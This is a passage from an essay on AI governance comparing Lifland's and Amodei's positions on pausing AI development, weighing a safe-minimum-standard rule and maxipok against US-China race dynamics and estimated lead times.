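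Lifland's own plan has elements of both rules. He wants to pause AI research and development as soon as possible and prevent existentially dangerous AI until people know with high confidence how to build it safely, which is effectively a safe minimum standard. If China refuses any agreement and seems determined to race, he would resume development as slowly as possible without losing. He would make this exception because he judges losing the race to be more dangerous than running it, not because of the cost of waiting. Someone who follows maxipok would reason the same way.

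Lifland and Amodei disagree largely about facts, and under either rule the choice between stopping and going ahead also depends largely on facts. Amodei thinks the right choices can make the risks very small, and hardly mentions international agreement as a condition. Lifland thinks getting the risks that low will take many years. By Amodei's estimate, American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. If a few months of extra safety work are enough, the United States could take that time on its own without losing its lead. If Lifland is right, the lead would run out long before the work was done, and a slowdown long enough to satisfy either rule would need China's agreement.
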